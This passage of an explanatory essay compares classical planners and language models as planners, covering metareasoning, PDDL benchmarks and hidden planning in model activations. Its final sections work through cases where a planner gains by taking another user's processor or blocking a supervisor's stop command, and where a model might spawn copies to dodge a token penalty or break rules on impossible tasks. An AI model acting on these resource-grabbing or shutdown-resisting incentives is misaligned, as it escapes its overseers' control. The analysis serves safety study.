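Monte Carlo tree search also has to choose which simulation to run next. Before AlphaZero, it used a rule called UCT, which came from the mathematics of slot machines. A gambler with several machines wants to learn which one pays best, but loses real money by playing the bad ones. The rule therefore avoids options that look poor.

Hay and colleagues objected that simulating a terrible move, unlike placing a bad bet, loses nothing. It takes no more time than simulating a good move. A rule designed for gamblers therefore examines poor-looking moves too rarely, even when a closer look might change the decision. The rule also doesn't specify when to stop simulating, because the theory behind it assumes that the gambler keeps playing.

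They tested their alternative in Pachi, a strong Go program, on a small 9 × 9 board. The program chose simulations from the current position by estimated value and stopped when no simulation was valuable enough to run. Deeper in the search, it still used UCT. It saved unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won up to 64% of its games against ordinary UCT. The advantage was smaller with many more simulations per move, because the saved simulations then added little.

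This Go program already treats computation as a resource. Using a simulation now means giving up what it could have contributed later in the game. The program can save simulations, but it has no action for getting more than the researchers allow.

### Planning while the clock runs

Classical planning assumes that nothing changes during the search. Suppose a ferry to C leaves at 10:00 and the truck needs 20 minutes to reach it. If the planner takes until 9:41 to find a plan that uses the ferry, the truck will miss it.

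The simplest way to account for planning time is to guess how long planning will take and make every deadline earlier by that amount. In *Temporal Planning while the Clock Ticks*, Cashmore, Coles and colleagues (2018) instead put the current time into the planner's time constraints. No action can start before the current time, and the planner discards a partial plan once it is too late to carry it out. They tested both methods on 300 problems in which factory robots have to complete an order.

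| Planner | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Allows 1 second for planning | 6 |
| Allows 2 seconds | 29 |
| Allows 3 seconds | 16 |
| Keeps track of the clock | **46** |

A short allowance gives the planner too little time to find a plan, and a long one rules out plans that the planner could still have started in time. Cashmore and colleagues also tried predicting how much longer the search would take, but this didn't help on these problems. The version with the most detailed prediction solved only 42 of them.

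A planner that keeps track of the clock must still decide how to divide its time. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two partial plans that each need five more minutes of computation and both expire in six minutes. A planner that alternates between them will finish neither.

They proved that finding the best division of time is NP-hard, even if the planner knows every deadline. They then tested a quick rule that gives each partial plan a score:

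score = −log(1 − *p*) / *e*

Here *e* is the length of time that would make the best use of the processor, and *p* is the chance that this much work will complete the plan before it expires. The full rule also has a bonus for early deadlines, but worked best with the bonus set to zero. In simulated tests, the rule produced a plan in time in 77% of runs on average, compared with 36% for giving each partial plan an equal turn and 38% for choosing at random.

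The rule can still start with the wrong plan. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success but needs five minutes, and plan B has a 50% chance and needs two. Their scores are 0.18 and 0.35, so the rule starts with B. If both expire in six minutes and B fails, there isn't time for A, which would have been the better choice.

In *Situated Temporal Planning Using Deadline-aware Metareasoning* (2021), Shperberg, Coles and colleagues improved the rule by measuring how much a delay would reduce each plan's chances. They built the improved rule into Cashmore's planner, which then found plans in time for significantly more problems. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) extends the approach to planners that start acting before the plan is complete. The delivery truck, for example, could leave for B immediately, since every plan begins that way.

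The planner may also have to decide whether to keep searching once it has a plan. *Situated Planning with Soft Goals* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a planner has time to develop only one of two partial plans. The safe one will certainly lead to a plan with a cost of 15. The risky one has a 50% chance of leading to a plan with a cost of 5, and otherwise leads to no plan. Having no plan at all costs 100.

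| Situation | Expected cost of the safe choice | Expected cost of the risky choice |
|---|---|---|
| No plan yet | **15** | 52.5 |
| A plan with a cost of 20 already exists | 15 | **12.5** |

Once the planner has a plan in reserve, it can take risks with its remaining time, because they affect only which plan it finds. Coles and colleagues list six test problems on which their planner and an earlier one gave different results. Their planner missed fewer optional goals on five of them.

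### When computing power becomes worth acquiring

These planners represent the passing of time, and some also estimate how their own search will go. But they can choose only which partial plan to work on, when to stop searching and, in some cases, when to start acting. Callaway and colleagues define computations as having "no external effects". If the delivery planner used metareasoning, it might accept the eight-step plan to save time, but it would still build its plans from the same sixteen actions.

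However, the formula implies a value for additional computing power, even if the planner cannot get any. If the planner with a 0.3 chance of improving its plan by 4 points had a second processor that could run an independent search at the same time, the chance that at least one search succeeds would be 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

| Option | Expected gain | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
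| Search for a second | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Rent another processor for 0.5 and search | 2.04 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| Take another user's processor and search | 2.04 | 1.00 | **1.04** |

An ordinary metareasoning planner has only the first two options. If a programmer added the other two and connected them to real machines, the planner would take the other user's processor, just as the delivery planner took the neighbour's truck. A penalty of more than 0.5 for taking the processor would make it rent one instead.

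Preventing interruption can become valuable in the same way. Suppose a planner needs another minute to find a plan worth 10 points, and there is a 20% chance that a supervisor will stop it first. If it has no plan yet, blocking the stop command is worth up to 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If it already has a plan worth 8 points that the supervisor can use, blocking the command is worth only 0.2 × (10 − 8) = 0.4 points. Keeping a usable plan ready therefore reduces the incentive to resist interruption, but doesn't remove it. Cashmore's planner can't act on such an incentive because none of its actions can move its deadlines.

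The delivery planner guarded its off switch after the programmer had made unloading depend on the computer. With metareasoning, the programmer does not need to add such a dependency, because more computation can improve decisions about almost any goal. Computing power is therefore plausibly one of the resources that the theorems on instrumental convergence describe.

Hay and colleagues' limit shows that a planner can reach a point where more computing power is of no use to it. Once the delivery planner has proved that no plan is shorter than six steps, perfect information about the plans has no value, so even a free processor is useless. With 100 packages and 10 trucks, further search could remain worthwhile for much longer. The limit also becomes a million times higher if a decision becomes a million times more valuable, or computation a million times cheaper.

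A metareasoning planner can also do harm with the computing power it already has if its penalty for computing time leaves out the delays its computation causes other programs. Engineers could limit how often the planner runs, as Perseverance's engineers did, or include those delays in the penalty if they could estimate them.

### Language models that ration their reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each *token*, a word or part of a word, takes time and computing power, so the model faces a similar choice about when to stop. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied Russell and Wefald's idea directly. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the reward they used in training:

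reward = log P(right answer with the reasoning) − log P(right answer without it) − γ × number of tokens

The constant γ sets the penalty for each token. Suppose the penalty is 0.005 and the model has a 20% chance of solving a hard problem without reasoning.

| Reasoning | Chance of the right answer | Gain | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 tokens | 80% | 1.39 | 0.50 | **0.89** |
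| 400 tokens | 90% | 1.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 |

On an easy problem, where 100 tokens raise the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 99%, the gain is 0.10 and the reward is −0.40, so the model does better to answer immediately. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, models trained this way wrote longer reasoning chains for harder problems.

The method takes its reward from rational metareasoning, but the model doesn't calculate the value of each computation as it works. Calculating this value requires the right answer, which is available only in training. After training, the model relies on learned habits about how much reasoning a problem needs, and these may be wrong for unfamiliar problems. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* also observes that the method tunes the model's existing reasoning without adding a separate part to monitor it.

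People can also set how much computation a model uses, as researchers did when they ran GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting in the test with the knife and the child. The model then doesn't have to decide how much the problem needs, though it can still waste the computation it gets.

A reward penalty for each token discourages long reasoning, but it covers only the tokens that developers count. If a model could start a second copy of itself and use the copy's answer, the penalty would not cover the copy's computation. Training with this reward could then encourage the model to get computation from elsewhere, unless the developers also counted that computation or gave the model no way to start a copy.

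## Do language models that plan share these features?

Language models now find valid plans about as often as the best classical planners do, although nobody programmed them to search. Corrêa and colleagues tested both on 360 newly generated tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the strongest classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. Classical planners are harmless largely because they have a closed domain model and a short list of actions. A language model can produce the same six-step delivery plan without either, so a correct plan is no evidence that the system that produced it is safe for the same reasons.

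### How language models caught up

Each model received the PDDL files for the task, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. The new block-stacking problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, a collection of tasks that researchers often use to test language models.

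Corrêa and colleagues repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, to see how much the models relied on the meaning of words. In the delivery problem, "drive truck A B" might become "xq7 f2 m9 k4". The renaming does not affect a classical planner, which uses names only as labels.

| Planner or model | Solved with normal names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | **245** | 231 |
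| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | **234** |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where a plan repeats the same few actions. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Some of the models' plans ran to hundreds of steps, and GPT-5 found a 1,729-step plan for a lift.

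The models needed far more computation to do this. DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, over a hundred times the classical planners' limit. A haulage firm that already has a good domain file would gain little by replacing its planner with a language model.

Until recently, most researchers who tested language models concluded that they could not plan. Early in 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp still wrote in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that the models "fail to plan reliably". In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models from that period on 93 tasks. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its "thinking" mode, solved 63.4%.

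Newer models still differ widely in how well they plan. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on four sets of PlanBench tasks, two of them with disguised names, in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% or more of every set by writing the plan directly, while GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%. One model's failure is therefore weak evidence of what language models in general can do.

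### A familiar puzzle behind unfamiliar names

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before its answers and found that the model often identified Sokoban from the structure of the actions, even when every name was a random string. It also identified block stacking, floor painting and freight transport, but never the lift, sandwich, rover or spanner domains.

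This recognition explains little of the model's success. Scrambling the names reduced the number of solved tasks by seven both in the four domains that Gemini recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

Recognizing what a file describes matters more for safety than for the score. The delivery planner has only the information in its file. Gemini received an equally closed file but related it to things it had learned elsewhere. If a file contains a barrier but nothing about the bridge behind it, a language model might still infer a reason for the barrier and warn the user. It might also work out who guards the barrier and what would distract them. A classical planner can't take an off switch into account if its file omits it, but a language model could, because it learned about off switches in training.

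A system that recognises a well-known puzzle under scrambled names might also recognise a simulated fault, such as the stuck camera switch on Deep Space 1. Such recognition could not cause harm in the experiment with the 360 tasks, because VAL accepted only the actions in the file.

Older models depend much more on the words used. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) took 40 block-stacking tasks and renamed more and more of the facts and actions. The open model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. It never declined to answer, but it wrote more steps that were malformed or impossible at that point. The individual figures are rough because there were only 40 tasks, but the structure of each task stayed the same, so the renaming must account for the overall fall.

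Sensitivity to words can also be useful. A language model may avoid an action called "steal truck" because of its name, and scrambling the names would remove the only hint that the action is theft.

### When the model writes the plan

Unlike a classical planner, a language model that writes a plan directly can break a precondition at any step. Goebel and Zips found that 73.4% of the steps planned by o1 could be executed, compared with 13.9% for Llama 405B. A validator can reject plans with broken preconditions if someone runs it before execution begins.

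The problem gets worse when the model acts step by step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) described 50 tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a PDDL version hidden from the model. The model either wrote a complete plan or used tools to inspect or change the state. In the version with tools, a single impossible action ended the attempt.

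The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a plan, but no combination solved more than 40% by acting. Acting shouldn't be harder, because a model could write out the whole plan first and then carry it out. The models changed the state far more often than they looked at it. Some of the models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, were old by late 2026, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do.

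Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of their attempts, whereas a classical planner can prove by a complete search that no plan exists. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests, the validator stopped whatever the models tried instead. Models with a wider set of tools would have the most to gain from breaking the rules when a task is impossible, as did the language models that had little chance of beating Stockfish fairly.

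### When the model writes the file

A language model can also write the PDDL description and leave the search to a classical planner. In La Malfa and colleagues' system, a user describes a problem in ordinary language and the program goes through these steps without human help:

1. A language model turns the description into a structured list of objects, goals and constraints, and then into PDDL files.
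2. A classical planner looks for a plan.
3. A validator reports errors, and further language-model calls revise the files.
4. After at most four rounds, a language model translates the plan back into ordinary language.

The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

| Tasks | Model writes the plan | Model writes the file, planner searches |
|---|---|---|
| Moving crates between depots | 21.3% | 90.0% |
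| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% |
| Block stacking, disguised names | 33.3% | 100% |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7.3% | 100% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% |

The planner helped a lot on tasks that need long sequences of actions, but it didn't help with planning trips and meetings, where the difficulty is satisfying many conditions at once. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well without the planner on all seven tasks.

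Hybrids can also be more robust to renaming. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that on two block-stacking sets with renamed vocabularies, direct planning by language models fell to 0%, while its own combination of a language model and PDDL planning solved 74.0% and 78.7%.

In this arrangement, the search is still confined to a closed domain model, as in any classical planner, and every plan is valid for the file. But the language model, rather than a person, determines what the file contains. Suppose a user writes, "Get both packages to C. There's a barrier on the road." If the model includes "remove barrier" as an available action in the file, the shortest plan removes the barrier, although nobody chose to allow this.

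The rounds of revision add another risk. When a person writes the file, a report that no plan exists is useful information. A program that treats the same report as an error may "repair" the file by adding the missing action or dropping a precondition. The planner would then return a plan that is valid for the repaired file, which allows more than the real world does. Someone has to compare the file with the world, but this may seem unnecessary once the language model has translated the plan into pleasant prose.

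### When the model writes part of the search

A language model has much less influence on the result if people write the domain file and the model supplies only the heuristic. For each of eight domains, Corrêa and colleagues asked a language model for 25 heuristics in Python, tried them all on training tasks and kept the best. One heuristic that DeepSeek R1 wrote for block stacking adds 1 for each block in the wrong place, plus 2 for every block on top of it.

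A slow, educational planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks with DeepSeek R1's heuristics and 243 with FF's heuristic. A much faster planner solved 324 with its best traditional heuristic. The experiments cost about $7 in total.

Many of the heuristics were bad. Of those that DeepSeek R1 wrote, 8.5% crashed on every training task, as did 64.5% of those from a smaller version of the model. A bad heuristic could not make a plan invalid, because the search uses it only to decide which state to examine next. If a language model wrote a nonsensical heuristic for the delivery problem, the planner might take longer or return the eight-step plan, but it would still build the plan from the same sixteen actions.

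The language model can instead write a program that picks each action. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, wrapped such programs in code that replaces any impossible action with a random possible one. Their planner uses either the program alone or a search guided by it, whichever worked better on training tasks. It solved 630 of 900 tasks, compared with 557 for LAMA. The programs alone solved every task in six domains and none in Sokoban or floor painting.

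These plans are valid but can be wasteful. In freight transport, some had up to 100 times the cost of LAMA's plans because the program sometimes chose actions that undid earlier ones. A plan passes the goal test even if a truck drives back and forth for a week before it delivers the packages. The truck would burn a lot of fuel and spend more time on roads where something can go wrong, but a file without fluents for fuel or traffic doesn't represent these effects.

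The programs can produce efficient plans. *GenePlan* (2026) repeatedly revised such programs to improve them, and they scored 0.91 for plan cost, where 1 matches the best known plan. The classical planner Fast Downward scored 0.93 with half an hour per task.

Scrambling the names has mixed effects on this kind of work. In *GenePlan*, removing the names severely reduced GPT-4o's ability to write working programs. Chen and colleagues found that heuristics written from scrambled files did better in three domains and worse in two, and they had no firm explanation.

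### A proof, and a sandbox

Pereira and colleagues' planner, LeanPlan, needs heuristics that never overestimate, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic with a proof of this property. The proof may rely on assumptions about the domain, such as that no more than one block sits directly on another. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it searches and rejects any task that violates them. It rejected three of 1,170 test tasks.

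The checks also found a human error in one of the competition's training files for floor painting. The file marked a tile as clear even though a robot occupied it, so a second robot could drive onto it. In a real factory, a valid plan based on that file could have caused a collision. LeanPlan caught the error only because the proof happened to need the assumption that an occupied tile is not clear. Pereira and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply to the PDDL model, and that an inaccurate model can still lead to unsafe plans.

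GPT-5.6 Sol had much more freedom than the planner it helped to build. It spent an average of about 70 minutes on each domain, writing code, compiling it and running the planner to see what went wrong. The researchers kept it in a sandbox that blocked access to the test tasks and limited which files it could change. They forbade commands that let a programmer skip a proof, and a separate program checked the finished files for those commands. That program also rebuilt everything from scratch, because the researchers did not rely on the model's report of success.

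Classical planners do not need such precautions because they cannot read their own tests or fake a proof. The advantage of LeanPlan's arrangement is that people need the precautions only once per domain, because the planner runs without the language model after the separate program has accepted a heuristic.

The table compares the arrangements.

| What the language model writes | What still works as in a classical planner | Where errors enter |
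|---|---|---|
| The plan | Only listed actions get through, if a validator checks the plan | Any step, and the judgement whether a plan exists at all |
| The PDDL file | The search, and the validity of plans for that file | The objects, actions and goal in the file |
| A program that picks actions | The file and the validity of plans | Very long plans, or no plan |
| A heuristic | The file, the search and the validity of plans | Slower searches and longer plans |

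### Planning that nobody can read in the output

The reasoning text Gemini wrote shows at least part of how it reached a plan. Some planning also happens in a language model's internal activations before it writes anything, much like the look-ahead Jenner and colleagues found in a chess network.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it already represented "rabbit" internally as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. *ParaScopes* (2025) counts this kind of analysis among the strongest evidence that language models plan.

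A language model could end up at a rhyme without planning it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes a test with two conditions. An internal feature must represent a later word in advance, and suppressing that feature must also change the words leading up to that word. If only the last word changed, the model would have chosen a rhyme without preparing for it.

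*Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a related distinction between information about the future that researchers can read out of a network and information that the network uses. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to keep its plan for a rhyme at the line break. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links such planning to model size, which would make it more common in the models people now use.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. Models also kept some information about correct continuations they did not write. But their predictions relied most on recent computations, which suggests that models do much of the work for each word shortly before writing it.

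A validator such as VAL can't inspect a plan of this kind, because it reads only the steps that a model prints. It would accept the same six steps whatever else the network represented while printing them. The evidence so far concerns rhymes and other short stretches of text, not hidden plans with hundreds of actions. For its hardest planning tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, and it wrote more when the names were scrambled. This suggests that long plans still depend heavily on text that people can read, although that text may not contain everything that influenced the plan.

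### Scores on the four features

The arrangements differ in how many of the classical planner's features they keep.

| Feature | Model writes only a heuristic | Model writes the PDDL file | Model writes a plan for a validator | Model acts through tools or a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model of the world | Kept | Kept during the search, but the language model sets its limits | Lost | Lost |
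| Narrow outputs | Kept | Limited to actions that the language model listed | Kept | Lost |
| Weak search | As strong as a good classical planner | As strong as a good classical planner | As strong as a good classical planner for the best models | Varies, and improves with more attempts |
| Planner absent from its own model | Kept | Kept unless the file includes it | Not assured | Not assured |

The last column has become much more important in 2026. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, as a controller for robots. The tests covered 12 sets of simulated tasks and eight configurations of real robots, including arms, a wheeled machine and a humanoid. Before the simulated tasks, the model studied recordings of successful attempts, when available, and wrote itself notes and small programs. On the real robots, it sometimes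 moved the camera to get a better view for its next step.

These outputs cover a far wider range than chess moves or rover waypoints, and more time makes the model considerably stronger. On one set of simulated tasks for robot arms, allowing ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%. It used the extra steps to notice failures and try something else. On real robots, safety limits and wear on the machinery made repeated attempts much less practical.

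Astra's mistakes are nearly the reverse of a classical planner's. While it worked on its current step, it could lose track of other changes it had made, such as a refrigerator it had left open. A classical planner with a fluent for "refrigerator open" tracks it exactly to the end of the plan, but closes the door only if the goal or a constraint requires it. The language model has the common-sense knowledge that refrigerators should be shut, without needing such a requirement, but it left this one open anyway. So a system can have common sense about side effects and still fail to act on it.

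The model also had trouble judging whether it had succeeded, and it couldn't reliably recover from mistakes that were hard to undo. In tests where time kept running, the scene sometimes changed while the model was still reasoning, much as the ferry left without the delivery truck.

There is least evidence about whether these systems take account of themselves when they plan. To control a robot, Astra has to represent the robot's body, and without demonstrations it struggled to position that body correctly. But it could represent the body without representing the computer it runs on or the people who can stop it. The 360 planning tasks can't settle the question either, because none of the eight domains contains a computer, a supervisor or an off switch.

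Language models have learned about all three from their training text, and much about language models too. A programmer had to write the computer and its switch into the delivery planner's file, but a language model that acts through tools needs no such entry. It can often infer from its situation that its task depends on the computer. Whether it can do anything about the switch depends on the tools people give it, and whether it would try depends on what its training has taught it to pursue.
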